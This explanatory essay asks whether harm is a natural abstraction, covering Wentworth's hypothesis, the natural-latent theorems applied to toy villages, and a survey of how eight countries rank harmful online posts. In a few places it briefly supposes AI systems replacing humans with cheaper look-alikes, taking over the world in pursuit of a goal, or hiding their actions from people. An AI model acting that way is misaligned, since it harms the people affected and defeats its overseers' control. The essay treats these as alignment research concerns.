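# Whether harm is a natural abstraction that more capable world models converge on

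## What does it mean to ask whether harm is a natural abstraction?

The natural abstraction hypothesis is a conjecture about why different minds might end up with the same concepts. Roughly, the idea is that certain short summaries of the physical world are useful to almost anyone who wants to predict it, that many kinds of mind learn those summaries, and that ordinary human concepts are among them. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend), has developed the idea since 2020. His usual examples are physical, such as gases, gears and trees. Harm is a much harder case. People want AI systems to avoid harm, but instructing a system to do so only works if it has a concept that the word can refer to. Any mind that models the world well enough may arrive at the concept of harm, much as it arrives at temperature. Or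 "harm" may be a loose collection of things that humans grouped together for their own reasons, and a different mind would sort the same events some other way.

### World models, ontologies and abstractions

A system might predict whether the lid of a sealed jar of air will pop when someone warms the jar. It does this with a *world model*, the internal model it uses to predict what it observes and what would follow from actions. That model could track the position and velocity of every molecule, or just the temperature, volume and amount of air. Both models would correctly predict whether the lid pops, but they have different *ontologies*. An ontology is the set of objects, properties and categories a world model uses to describe things, and only the second model's ontology includes temperature.

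Temperature is an *abstraction*, a summary that keeps some information about a system and drops the rest. Formally, an abstraction is a function f that takes the complete low-level description X and returns something much smaller, f(X). *Natural Abstractions* (Jenner, Lang and Chan, 2023), a long review of Wentworth's work, gives the example of a computer. One could describe a running program as electrons moving through chips, but the voltages at certain points are enough to predict nearly everything of interest. For most purposes, an idealized logic circuit is enough, without the exact voltages.

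Since f can throw away any information, most abstractions are useless, and we need to explain why temperature isn't. Wentworth argues in *The Plan* (2025) that every collision between two molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities. Even a superintelligence would start with some small error, so it would soon know nothing useful about individual molecules. But collisions don't change the total energy, the number of molecules or the size of the container, so after a short time those are the only numbers anyone can use to predict the gas. For a fixed amount of gas, knowing the energy is equivalent to knowing the temperature. This limit comes from the gas rather than the observer's brain, so a human, an alien and a machine would all have to use the same numbers.

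### Three claims in one hypothesis

Wentworth introduced the mathematics in June 2020, judging by the dates in *Natural Abstraction*, an index of posts on LessWrong, the online forum where he publishes. In April 2021 he split the hypothesis into three claims in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*.

One of them, which he calls abstractability, is that for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system. "Far away" can mean distant in space, in time or along a chain of causes. A gear contains a huge number of atoms, but its rotation angle is enough to predict the rest of the gearbox. Billions of things could conceivably affect a sled's speed down a hill, including the phase of the moon, but in practice an experimenter who controls about a dozen of them gets the same speed every time.

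Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries. Wentworth regards it as the more mathematical part, which would ideally yield theorems about which abstractions different learners pick up in different environments. He and his colleagues later attempted part of this by working out the conditions for what they call natural latents.

The third claim, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are the ones people use in everyday thought and language. This does not follow from the other two, because the world could compress well and every capable machine could converge on the same compression, yet the resulting concepts could be ones that no human has. The claim seems safe for gases, but it is the one that matters most in deciding whether harm is a natural abstraction.

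The question resembles an old philosophical dispute about natural kinds, categories that match real divisions in the world rather than human convention. Jenner, Lang and Chan note that the two ideas differ on artifacts. A car is as good a candidate for a natural abstraction as a tree, but philosophers disagree about whether cars can be natural kinds.

Minds can have different concepts even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true. In the discussion under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, one commenter objected that a human concept can only be natural if it depends mostly on the thing it describes, and not on evolutionary or cultural history. He found this more plausible for "trees" than for "justice", which probably relies on innate social instincts. Wentworth replied that needs and values do influence which abstractions a mind picks up. People on an equatorial island may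 never form the concept of snow, and an alien with no interest in the Earth's surface would have no use for the concept of trees. But he expects the set of available abstractions to be roughly discrete, so a mind either has the tree concept or lacks it, with no continuous range of slightly different concepts in between.

On this account, harm would fail to be a natural abstraction if there were many slightly different harm-like concepts, all about equally useful for prediction, and nothing in the world favoured the human one. A system that lacks the concept because it never had to deal with creatures that can get hurt would not be a counterexample. The commenter's worry about justice applies almost as strongly to harm, and in reply Wentworth states an expectation about the menu but does not prove it. In 2024, AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to the field, answered the question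 of whether the hypothesis is true with "We don't know."

### Looking for a concept inside a network

Testing convergence in machines requires a way to tell what concepts a machine has. In a neural network, researchers start from the *representations*. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. It turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into long lists of numbers, and the representation is the pattern of numbers that encodes that input. A list of n numbers is also a point in n-dimensional space, so researchers can look at where the network puts different inputs.

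A *direction* in that space encodes a property if inputs with more of the property have representations further along it. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth pointed out that networks trained only for predictive power often represent "tree" with a single neuron, or with one direction in the space of a few neurons, even though nobody designed them to. He took that as evidence that "tree" is a natural abstraction.

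Researchers look for such things by training a *probe*, a simple classifier that tests whether some information can be read from the representations. They collect representations h of inputs that people have already labelled, such as photographs with and without trees, and fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive for one label and negative for the other. Then they test the probe on new inputs. The probe has to be simple because a powerful classifier could compute the answer itself, and its success would reveal little about the network.

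The same method works on brains. Another commenter on Wentworth's post described an experiment by Shinkareva and colleagues (2011), who recorded people's brain activity while they looked at words for tools and dwellings, and at drawings of them. The researchers trained a classifier on the word recordings of all but one participant, then tested it on the drawing recordings of the one left out. It reliably told tools from dwellings for 8 of the 12 participants. So the distinction takes a somewhat similar form in different people's brains, at least among people of similar background. A successful probe shows that a system contains the information, but finding out whether the system uses it requires a separate test.

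### Why it matters for telling an AI what to avoid

People care about high-level things. In the AXRP podcast episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth said that he cares about his pants, windows and trees, and not so much about quantum field fluctuations. Any instruction to a machine about what to protect therefore has to refer to such things, and the machine needs matching concepts.

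Learning word meanings from scratch would be impractical, as a counting argument from the same interview shows. If an image takes n bits to store, there are 2^n possible images and 2^(2^n) ways to sort them into "apple" and "not apple". Each labelled example rules out at most half of the remaining candidates, so a learner with no prior leanings needs about 2^n examples, which is far too many for any real photograph. Babies need only one or two, so they must already have a short list of things that words might mean, and natural abstractions would explain where that list comes from. If harm were on a machine's list too, a modest number of examples might be enough to pick it out; otherwise, the examples would also fit countless other rules.

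The alternative is to write a definition. In *What is Harm?*, Young (2025) uses information theory to argue that nobody can completely specify harm for a system when what counts as harm is determined outside the specification. If that is right, a more hopeful approach is to point to a concept the system already has. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because that concept might still differ from the one people meant.

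In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth compares his views with those of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about AI risk, and works through an extreme case in which human concepts do not translate into an AI's. Robust instruction-following would fail, because nothing inside the AI would correspond faithfully to the words of an instruction. Even a system with the goal of keeping humans around would use its own concept of "humans", and might replace them with something that fits that concept and takes fewer resources. Wentworth gave Yudkowsky a 10 to 20 percent chance of being right that natural abstraction fails.

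### Harm in ordinary speech

In everyday English, to harm someone is roughly to leave them worse off in some way that matters. Hardly anyone needs a theory to agree that breaking someone's arm, poisoning a well, or burning down a family's house with their savings in it is harm.

People disagree about other cases. An insult to a family's honour may do no physical or financial damage, yet in some places people regard it as a graver injury than a beating. People also disagree about whether a betrayal harms a victim who never discovers it, and whether standing by while a stranger drowns counts as harming the stranger. A surgeon's incision damages tissue but helps the patient, so some people call it a harm that the benefit outweighs, while others call it no harm at all. Philosophers and computer scientists have offered rival definitions. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022),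 for example, gives a formal definition that uses causal models to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

The undated research note *Convergence of abstractions* gives "cat" and "pain" as concepts that people mostly share, and "freedom" as one that they apply in conflicting ways. People seem to mostly agree on the central cases of harm, which are close to pain and injury, but to disagree about borderline cases, as they do with freedom.

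Yudkowsky has suggested a reason to expect trouble at such edges. Replying to Wentworth's 2024 post, he distinguished concepts whose boundaries depend only on facts about the environment, such as "apple" or "gluon", from reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals, such as "appealing" or "easy to understand". He expects AI systems to differ from people most on reflective concepts, and he counts human values among them. Wounded honour seems reflective in this sense, while a fracture does not. Another participant replied that an outsider can learn human reactions like any other facts, just as someone who met an intelligent alien species could, in principle, learn to predict what it finds easy to understand or regards as ethical without sharing its way of thinking. That seems right, but it leaves open whether a machine that predicts people well would group those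 facts under anything like a single concept.

### Having a concept and caring about it

People often conflate whether an AI system has a concept of harm, whether that concept covers the same cases as the human one, and whether the system cares about harm.

A model can predict harmful events without having the concept of harm. *Alignment By Default* imagines a model that simulates every molecule of some humans. Such a model could predict that a man will fall off a ladder, fracture his wrist and miss a month's pay, with nothing in its ontology that corresponds to harm, or even to a wrist. The information would be somewhere in the model, but an engineer would have to find it before using it. A system has the concept in the useful sense when something compact inside it, such as a direction that a probe can find, correlates with harm across many situations.

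The set of cases to which a concept applies is its *extension*, and two concepts can agree on every common case but have different extensions. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026), an essay that defends a weaker rival to Wentworth's view, gives an example from image recognition. Standard classifiers label a picture of an apple correctly, but after a barely visible change to the pixels, the same classifier labels it a toaster with high confidence, while a person still sees an apple. A machine could likewise agree with people that broken arms and burned houses are harms but disagree with them about cases nobody thought to check. People also disagree among themselves about harm, so they only partly share an extension for it. A fair comparison would test whether the machine matches people where they agree, and whether it represents uncertainty, or at least the dispute, where they don't.

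Understanding harm does not by itself make a system care about avoiding it. A poisoner needs as good a grasp of harm as a doctor does. Wentworth makes a similar point about his own programme, saying that an AI with a perfect specification of "strawberry on a plate" would deliver a real strawberry on a real plate, but might take over the world along the way. A system that has learned what humans dislike could also use that knowledge to hide what it does.

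The question of whether harm is a natural abstraction concerns the concept of harm and which things count as harm. A positive answer wouldn't settle whether a system that has the concept is motivated to avoid harm. A negative answer would be harder to work around. Developers could still train a system to avoid whatever their examples of harm had in common, but in an unfamiliar situation it would keep avoiding that common feature, whether or not it was what they meant by harm.

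## When must two models of the same world share a concept, and does harm qualify?

Two minds might share the concept of harm because they learned it from the same people, or because anyone who models the world well ends up with it. Only the second reason would make harm a natural abstraction. To tell the two apart, we need a condition that a concept either meets or doesn't. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give one in *Natural Latents* and prove two theorems about it. They ask when an agent that knows almost nothing about another agent's concepts can still be sure that they contain its own.

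### Two agents who agree on what they see

Two models can make the same predictions and have very different internal structures, a problem that Wentworth and Lorell trace to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. In their setup, two agents, Alice and Bob, both observe X1 and X2, which could be two chunks of gas on opposite sides of a container, or a hospital's file on a man and his neighbour's account of the same evening. The setup assumes only that Alice and Bob agree on how likely every combination of X1 and X2 is.

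Usually X1 and X2 depend on each other. If the hospital's file mentions a broken arm, the neighbour's account probably does too. Each agent explains this dependence with a latent, an unobserved variable in that agent's model. Alice's latent might be whether the man was injured. Bob's could be almost anything. Alice knows only that his latent, like hers, accounts for the whole dependence between X1 and X2. She wants to know whether hers is a function of his, meaning that anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could work out the value of hers.

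### Mediation and redundancy

The answer depends on two properties, and both involve *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, while a flip of a coin that lands heads 99 percent of the time has only about 0.08 bits because its outcome is easy to predict. H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after seeing X.

A latent *mediates* between X1 and X2 if they are independent given its value. For example, early rolls of a die with an unknown bias help to predict later ones, but only because they are evidence about the bias, so they don't help someone who already knows it. When mediation is only approximate, the error is I(X1; X2 | latent), the average number of bits that X1 and X2 still share for someone who knows the latent.

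A latent is *redundant* if either observation alone determines or nearly determines it, meaning that H(latent | X1) and H(latent | X2) are both at most some small number ε. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a picture of a bike, where any small patch of the bike shows its colour.

A *natural latent* has both properties. It holds all the information that the observations share, because it mediates, and only that information, because it is redundant. The temperature of a gas in a fixed container is an example. Distant chunks of the gas are independent given the temperature, and a thermometer in any one of them can measure it.

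A latent can have one property without the other. Either chunk is enough to tell whether the gas is hotter than 50 °C, so that fact is redundant. But it doesn't mediate, because each chunk still carries information about the exact temperature. The complete state of every molecule in the left-hand chunk trivially mediates, but nobody could recover it from the right-hand chunk.

*A visual guide to natural latents*, an introduction for beginners, explains the concept using a field of tulips and sunflowers. Height and colour are correlated across the whole field but not within either species, so species mediates between them. Species is also redundant, meaning that it can be inferred from either trait alone. A red flower must be a tulip, and a plant taller than 1.5 metres must be a sunflower. If two observers, Alice and Bob, set their cut-offs a few centimetres apart and Bob called the species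 "snarks" and "boojums", his snarks would still match her tulips with only a small error.

### Why every explanation contains the redundant facts

The central theorem states that any latent M that mediates between X1 and X2 determines any redundant latent R, whichever agents the latents belong to. *Natural Latents: The Math*, an earlier post on the same theory, gives the intuition by comparing M to the only pipe between X1 and X2. If both ends hold the same piece of information, it must have gone through the pipe, so someone who inspects the pipe can find it there.

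With errors included, for two observations, the theorem is

H(R | M) ≤ I(X1; X2 | M) + H(R | X1) + H(R | X2).

Wentworth and Lorell prove the inequality with diagrams, but *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* shows that a few standard facts about entropy are enough. One way to prove it is to split the uncertainty about R given M into the part that learning X1 would remove and the part that would remain. The part that would remain is at most H(R | X1), because also knowing M can't increase uncertainty on average. The part that X1 would remove is the information that X1 and R share given M, which is at most the information that X1 shares with R and X2 together given M. X1 shares I(X1; X2 | M) bits with X2, and any further information it shares with R is at most the uncertainty about R that remains once X2 is also known, which is at most H(R | X2). Adding these bounds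 gives the inequality.

In the paper's worked example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two batches nearly always agree, except when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, so seeing the second result leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates perfectly between the batches. By the theorem, knowing the bias must therefore leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's result.

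A natural latent is both a mediator and a redundant latent, so the theorem applies to it twice. Every mediator determines it, so it is the smallest complete explanation of the dependence. The natural latent also determines every redundant latent, so it is the most that can be learned from either observation alone. If Alice and Bob both have natural latents over the same observations, each latent determines the other, so the two carry the same information.

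For a fixed pair of observations, this uniqueness result nearly proves Wentworth's expectation that the available abstractions are roughly discrete. But the result holds exactly only when the natural latent is exact, and for harm the size of the error matters a good deal.

### When Alice can be certain

If Alice's latent is natural, translation is guaranteed, because Bob's latent mediates and every mediator determines hers. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob could use X1 itself as his latent. Once X1 is known, it is fixed and can't depend on X2, so mediation holds. He could also use X2, for the same reason. To be a function of any latent Bob might choose, Alice's latent must be a function of X1 alone and also of X2 alone, which is the redundancy condition. So if Alice's latent explains the dependence, translation is guaranteed if and only if her latent is natural.

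A concept that fails the test isn't guaranteed to be shared, but it may still turn up in every mind anyone ever meets. Alice's guarantee has to cover every possible Bob, including the one in this proof, who explains why a hospital's file matches a neighbour's account by positing the file itself. Most minds don't explain things so strangely, and two of them may well share a concept that isn't natural, perhaps because they have similar brains or learned from the same books.

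Passing the test guarantees only that Alice's latent can be computed from Bob's, not that Bob uses it. For example, a model could simulate every molecule of a man without having a concept of a wrist.

Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that a model would tend to use natural latents. A system with limited bandwidth between its inputs and its predictions benefits from carrying only the smallest complete explanation, and a system that has to cope when one input fails benefits from tracking whatever shows up in all its inputs. Natural latents fit both descriptions. The argument is plausible, but it is an intuition about what tends to happen, and they don't present it as a theorem.

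### Injury, dishonour and harm in numbers

The paper doesn't discuss harm, but it is easy to try the conditions on it with invented numbers.

Suppose that half the men in a group were injured, and that a hospital and a neighbour each report on every man, independently, with 99 percent accuracy. Given whether a man was injured, the two reports are independent, so injury mediates perfectly between them. Each report leaves only about 0.08 bits of doubt about whether he was injured, so plain injury is nearly a natural latent. By the theorem, any other latent that fully explains why the reports agree can leave at most 0.16 bits of doubt about whether the man was injured. A standard inequality limits the probability that the best guess from that latent is wrong to half the remaining doubt in bits, which here is 8 percent.

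The reports can be less reliable if there are enough of them. One witness who is right 90 percent of the time leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, while a group of three such witnesses leaves 0.14 and a group of five leaves 0.04. A fact that leaves many independent traces is therefore close to natural even when each trace is unreliable. Wentworth and Lorell use the same approach with the die, comparing the first 500 rolls with the second 500 rather than one roll with another.

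Now suppose harm means "injured or dishonoured". A surgeon records every injury and a village gossip records every dishonour, both without error. Half the men were injured and, independently, half were dishonoured. If the surgeon recorded an injury, the man was certainly harmed. If she didn't, there is a 50% chance that he was dishonoured and therefore harmed, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. On average, the surgeon's record leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty about harm, and so does the gossip's.

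Harm fails the mediation condition too. Someone who learns that a man was harmed, and then that he wasn't injured, can conclude that he was dishonoured. So once we know that he was harmed, the surgeon's record carries information about the gossip's, although the two records are otherwise independent. This is Berkson's paradox. The records share about 0.25 bits of information among the three quarters of men who were harmed, or about 0.19 bits averaged over everyone.

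The theorem's bound for this case is 1 bit, but the total uncertainty about harm was only 0.81 bits, so the bound guarantees nothing. No guarantee could exist here, because the two records are independent. Bob therefore needs no latent to explain them, and an empty latent carries no information about harm. A good model of this village keeps one variable for injury and another for dishonour. Replacing both with harm would lose information and add a dependence that wasn't there.

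Finally, harm becomes nearly natural if the definition stays the same but injury and dishonour agree 95 percent of the time in the village, perhaps because attackers like to humiliate their victims and injured men lose their standing. Each record then leaves 0.14 bits of doubt about harm, and the leftover dependence falls to about 0.002 bits. Any latent that fully explains the records can leave at most 0.29 bits of doubt about harm, so the best guess from it is wrong at most 14 percent of the time.

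| Concept and circumstances | Doubt left by each record (bits) | Dependence left between the records (bits) | Most doubt another complete explanation can leave (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury, with two reports that are 99 percent accurate | 0.08 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Injury or dishonour, unrelated to each other | 0.50 | 0.19 | No guarantee |
| Injury or dishonour, agreeing 95 percent of the time | 0.14 | 0.002 | 0.29 |

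A mixed concept is natural to the degree that its parts occur together. The doubt left by each record falls gradually, from 0.36 bits at 80 percent agreement to 0.23 at 90 percent, with no sharp threshold. Because the definition of harm was the same in both villages, we can't settle whether harm is natural by analysing the word, and would have to find out how often broken bones, lost savings, grief and disgrace happen to the same people.

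Even in the village where harm does well by the theorem's standard, the theorem doesn't determine exactly which cases count as harm. "Injured and dishonoured" has the same errors there as "injured or dishonoured", and "injured" alone gets the same guarantee of 0.29 bits. These concepts differ only in the 5 percent of cases where a man suffered one thing without the other, and the theorem allows enough error to cover all of those cases. So Alice and Bob could each have a nearly natural concept, both call it "harm", and disagree about every man who was dishonoured but not injured. Disputed cases in ordinary speech are often like this. A surgeon's incision damages tissue without causing a loss, and an undiscovered betrayal wrongs someone without distressing them.

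Small errors can also mislead when the events are rare. Suppose that only 1 percent of men are injured and 1 percent dishonoured, independently. Each record then leaves about 0.08 bits of doubt about harm, the same as for injury in the first case. But the initial doubt was only 0.14 bits, so each record removes less than half of it. Any test on real data must therefore compare the errors with the entropy of the concept.

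### The same facts with different witnesses

Both agents also have to divide the evidence into X1 and X2 in the same way, and the result for harm depends heavily on how they do it. In the village where injury and dishonour are unrelated, we could replace the surgeon and the gossip with two neighbours who each know everything about everyone. Either neighbour could tell whether a man was harmed, so harm would be perfectly redundant. But it still wouldn't mediate, because both neighbours know exactly what happened to him. Even given whether he was harmed, their accounts would share another 1.19 bits on average.

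The natural latent in this case is the pair, injury and dishonour together. Harm isn't natural, but it is redundant, so the central theorem still applies to it, and anyone who fully explains why the neighbours agree can compute whether a man was harmed. They can also compute "injured but not dishonoured", "exactly one of the two" and every other way of sorting the four possible outcomes into yes and no. There are fourteen of these, leaving out "always" and "never", and nothing in the theorem favours "injured or dishonoured" over the rest. Harm is like "hotter than 50 °C" here, because the reason to draw a line somewhere on the thermometer comes from people's worry about scalded hands and not from the gas.

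Other wrongs do even worse when the evidence comes in separate pieces. Suppose a man promises his friend that he will vote for one of two options, and betrays him if he votes for the other. If the promise and the vote are independent coin flips, neither one alone gives any evidence of betrayal, so each leaves the full 1 bit of doubt. Once we know whether he betrayed his friend, the promise reveals the vote exactly, which is another full bit of dependence. Betrayal is a relation between the two pieces, so a test of what each piece reveals by itself will miss it. Harm may have the same problem if it means being worse off than one would otherwise have been, because that is also a comparison.

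Physical objects have this problem too, since nobody could recognize a dog from one of its atoms. Wentworth has acknowledged that requiring every part to reveal the latent is too strict for most everyday abstractions. He also thinks that requiring the latent only to survive the loss of any single part is too weak, because one can remove far more than one atom and still recognize the dog. The right condition presumably lies in between, but an obvious candidate fails because one can construct artificial variables that satisfy it by hiding information across many parts.

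Institutions can have the opposite effect. Suppose the village has two judges who both apply the rule "injured or dishonoured", each with 99 percent accuracy and with independent errors. If X1 and X2 are their verdicts, harm mediates perfectly, and each verdict leaves only about 0.07 bits of uncertainty about it. The concept that failed with the surgeon and the gossip now does as well as plain injury, although the village and the men are the same. When people act on a concept, they leave evidence of it in many places, which can make it natural for anyone who has to predict people.

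This complicates an example in *A visual guide to natural latents*, which describes "things that are polite to do in Victorian society" as a less natural category than tulips because an outsider wouldn't quickly learn it from a few examples. Yet if every guest in a drawing room winces at the same remarks, any one guest's face shows whether a remark was rude, and politeness could pass the test. The guide also points out that a latent is natural only relative to a dataset, and that painting every tulip blue would require a new model. A concept can therefore be natural relative to what one society does and says, and still be specific to that society. For harm to be a natural abstraction in the sense that matters for other minds, it would have to pass the test on evidence other than people's opinions about harm, or on the opinions of people who don't all apply the same rule.

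*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (March 2026) explains a later theory by Sam Eisenstat, in which a model can have a separate latent for every subset of the observations instead of a single latent that all of them share. In a village with two surgeons and two gossips, such a model could attach a latent for injury to the surgeons' records and one for dishonour to the gossips'. Eisenstat scores a model by how little unnecessary information it attaches to each group of observations. If two models get perfect scores, each latent, taken together with all the broader latents above it, carries the same information in both. The agreement theorem for natural latents follows as a special case.

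A perfect score also requires that any one observation be enough to infer every latent attached to it. Harm would need a variable attached to all four records, so each record would have to contain information about that variable. If injury and dishonour are unrelated, the four records share no such information. The theory would still guarantee that two such models agree on the parts of harm, but not on harm as a single concept.

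### When there is no natural latent

Two observations, X1 and X2, often have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some feature of X1 always equals some feature of X2, and the observations are independent given that shared feature. Noise usually rules this out. *Natural Latents: The Math* notes that if every combination of observations has nonzero probability, an exact natural latent exists only when the observations are independent, in which case it is empty. Practical applications therefore rely on approximate natural latents, which can also be missing.

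The post's counterexample is two flips of a coin with an unknown bias. The bias would explain any tendency of the flips to match, but a single flip reveals too little about it. A similar problem arises with two witnesses who are each right 90 percent of the time. Injury explains why their reports tend to agree, but each report leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether the men were injured. Without a latent, 0.32 bits of dependence between the reports go unexplained. Neither injury nor the absence of a latent therefore meets the standard for a good natural latent, even though the men either were injured or weren't. A concept can fail the test just because the observers haven't seen enough.

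A looser definition requires only that X1 add nothing to what X2 reveals about the latent, and vice versa. Nobody has to be able to recover the latent itself. It took the researchers some time to connect this definition to the strict one. A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a post from August 2025, gave the example of a bathroom's temperature, which affects whether the mirror fogs up and whether you have goosebumps. Neither reveals the temperature, but once you have seen one, the other may add no information about it. The strict natural latent in this example is whether the temperature is above or below a threshold. Another reader noticed that this only works if the mirror and your skin react at about the same temperature, which is the same condition that applied to injury and dishonour.

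The August 2025 post contained a proof that whenever a loose natural latent exists, a strict one exists too, with errors not much larger. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a mistake that Wentworth and Lorell could not repair. A year later, Lorell proved the result with the help of AI models and verified the proof in Lean, a proof checker (*Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, 2026). The proof shows that for any two observations with finitely many values, some function of them has a total error at most 1,771 times that of the best loose latent.

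In the comments, contributors reduced that factor to 96. This is still too large to be much use, because a loose latent with a total error of 0.01 bits would guarantee only a strict one with an error of at most 0.96 bits. Lorell's experiments suggest that the true factor is around 2, and one contributor has shown that it is at least 1.948. If the factor is that small, the strict definition rules out very little that the loose one allows. The 2025 theorems use the strict definition from the start, so they never depended on the faulty proof.

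Alice and Bob must also agree on the probabilities of what they observe. Two people from the same village may roughly agree, but a system that predicts injuries far better than any doctor disagrees with the doctor about the probabilities of X1 and X2. The guarantee covers only the observations on which their predictions still match.

### Objections from 2023

Jenner, Lang and Chan reviewed the theory two years before these theorems appeared in their current form. They found the basic idea promising but thought Wentworth was too optimistic about how much of the theory was in place. The 2025 paper answers some of their objections but not others.

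One complaint was that the theorems were about infinite distances. The main result at the time was Wentworth's Telephone theorem, which concerns information passed along a chain of variables, as in the children's game. As the chain grows infinitely long, the information either arrives intact or is lost. But real abstractions apply at finite distances. For example, a gear's rotation speed matters to someone a few feet away but not to someone in another galaxy. *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, an appendix to the review, adds that the theorem does not show that the surviving summary is small, although Wentworth had sometimes cited it for that. The 2025 theorems address the complaint about distance well, because they apply to any two observations, near or far, and have explicit error bounds. The general bound gets worse as the number of observations grows, but grouping the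 observations into two large sets largely avoids this. How small the summaries are is still an empirical question.

The reviewers also objected that the claims about redundancy and about minimal latents had only rough proof sketches. Wentworth and Lorell now give full proofs of their own versions of these claims.

The reviewers' objection about encoding still stands. Entropy measures how much information is present, not how hard it is to extract. Their example is a scrambling function that is easy to apply and practically impossible to reverse. A scrambled message contains all the information in the original but is useless to anyone who wants to read it. Wentworth agreed at the time and said the issue was his main focus, but the 2025 theorems are still entirely about entropy. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, a post on the strict definition, explains that "determined by" in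 that definition means only that little entropy remains. Bob's latent could therefore determine whether a man was harmed but encode that information in a form no engineer could ever extract, which would be little help in telling a machine what to avoid.

No one has fully answered the worry about how to divide a system into variables, either. The reviewers imagined two particles on a line that are always on the same side of zero. If the variables are the two positions, each reveals which side the particles are on. But physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and that description removes the redundancy. Wentworth replied that physical influence is local, so the structure of the world strongly favours dividing it up by location. One reviewer was unconvinced because he thought the centre of mass was a perfectly reasonable thing to track.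 The theorems in the 2025 paper explicitly assume agreement on the division, so they are correct but leave the problem unsolved. Locality helps somewhat with gases and gears, but it is less clear how it would settle the right way to divide up evidence about harm from a surgeon, a gossip and two neighbours.

The largest gap is whether real minds use natural latents at all. The reviewers pointed out that the mathematics did not support several of the hypothesis's main claims, including that different systems learn the same abstractions. Wentworth and Lorell write that this question was not their main focus, and they offer only the informal argument about bandwidth and unreliable inputs. Another reader of the review wanted the theory to draw on the study of learning, because some natural concepts may still take too much data or computation to learn.

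Finally, Jenner, Lang and Chan worried that no major experiments had been done. The 2025 paper adds none, but it cites some encouraging signs: babies learn words from a handful of examples, researchers find human-like concepts inside neural networks, and separately trained networks seem to represent things in similar ways. None of these findings measures mediation or redundancy for a particular concept. To do that for harm, someone would have to choose observations that don't already contain people's verdicts, estimate how much uncertainty about harm remains after each one, and check how much information the observations still share once harm is known. The toy villages suggest the answer would depend mostly on how often the different kinds of harm happen to the same person.

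## Do people in different societies count the same things as harm?

The toy villages had a built-in definition of harm, so the only question was how well it fitted the evidence. Real people may not share a definition. If a Fijian farmer and a Californian office worker count the same events as harms, despite their different laws, religions and languages, something other than local custom presumably guides their judgments. If they disagree, a machine that learns the concept from people has no single concept to learn.

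People in different societies have similar brains and often learn from the same sources, so agreement among them about harm is only weak evidence that very different minds would agree too. Disagreement is hard to interpret. Two people may rate an insult differently because they mean different things by harm, or because they expect the insult to affect the victim differently.

### Harmful posts in eight countries

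Social media companies mostly apply one set of rules worldwide, so researchers have a practical reason to ask whether users in different countries agree about what is harmful. *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) reports a Facebook-funded survey of 1,696 Facebook users, about 200 in each of eight countries. The researchers took 66 types of harmful content from an earlier analysis of platforms' rules, ranging from clickbait to child exploitation imagery, and showed each participant a random half of them.

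Instead of rating harm directly, participants typed in how much they would fine the person who posted each imagined post and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. They could enter zero if they thought the post was harmless, and there was no upper limit. The researchers rescaled everyone's answers to the same range, then averaged the fines and the spending to get a severity score for each type of post in each country. When Americans rated how upsetting the posts were on an ordinary five-point scale, child exploitation imagery scored less than twice as high as clickbait. On the open-ended money scale, it scored almost 15 times as high.

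No two countries produced the same ranking, and Jiang and colleagues emphasize the disagreement, but their data also suggest that the differences were moderate. The rank correlation between two countries is 1 if they put all 66 types in the same order, and around 0 if their orders are unrelated. Across the 28 pairs of countries, it averaged about 0.76 and ranged from 0.63, for Egypt and Vietnam, to 0.89, for India and the Philippines. Only about 100 people per country rated each type, and the resulting noise tends to lower correlations, so the real agreement is probably somewhat higher.

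The table shows how people in each country ranked some of the broader topics. Each number is the median rank of the posts in that topic, where 1 is the most severe and 66 the least.

| Topic | All participants | Most severe ranking | Least severe ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable groups, such as abused children | 10 | United States (5.5) | Egypt (18.5) |
| Harm on a mass scale, such as terrorism | 23 | Egypt (15) | Turkey (42) |
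| Violence | 31 | United States (23) | Philippines (46) |
| Regulated goods, such as drugs | 31.5 | Vietnam (23) | Egypt (48.5) |
| Sexual content | 36 | Egypt (21.5) | Vietnam (43.5) |
| Spam and platform abuse | 60.5 | Indonesia and Vietnam (56.5) | Egypt and Turkey (61.5) |

The countries' rankings agreed most at the top and bottom of the list. Every country had at least one type of post that endangers children or other vulnerable people in its top six, and clickbait came last in six countries and second to last in the other two. Some of this agreement is a side effect of ranking. A type of post with an average rank near the top can't be far from the top in many countries, but one with an average rank of 33 could be 33rd everywhere, or first in half the countries and 65th in the rest. Still, if the rankings had been random, hardly any type of post would have averaged near either end.

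Countries disagreed much more about the middle of the list. The highest and lowest country rankings differed by 45 places for posts that sexualize minors, 45 for posts that depict self-injury, and 43 for marijuana sales. Participants in Vietnam and Indonesia took marijuana sales seriously, while those in Brazil and the United States mostly didn't. For 18 of the 66 types, the rankings differed by at least half the length of the list.

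Opinions differed less than these gaps in rank suggest, because neighbouring posts in the middle had similar scores. On the researchers' fitted curve for the American data, moving up twenty places multiplies the severity by about 1.8. On the Indian curve, the same move multiplies the severity by only about 1.35, so a modest change of opinion could move a post a long way.

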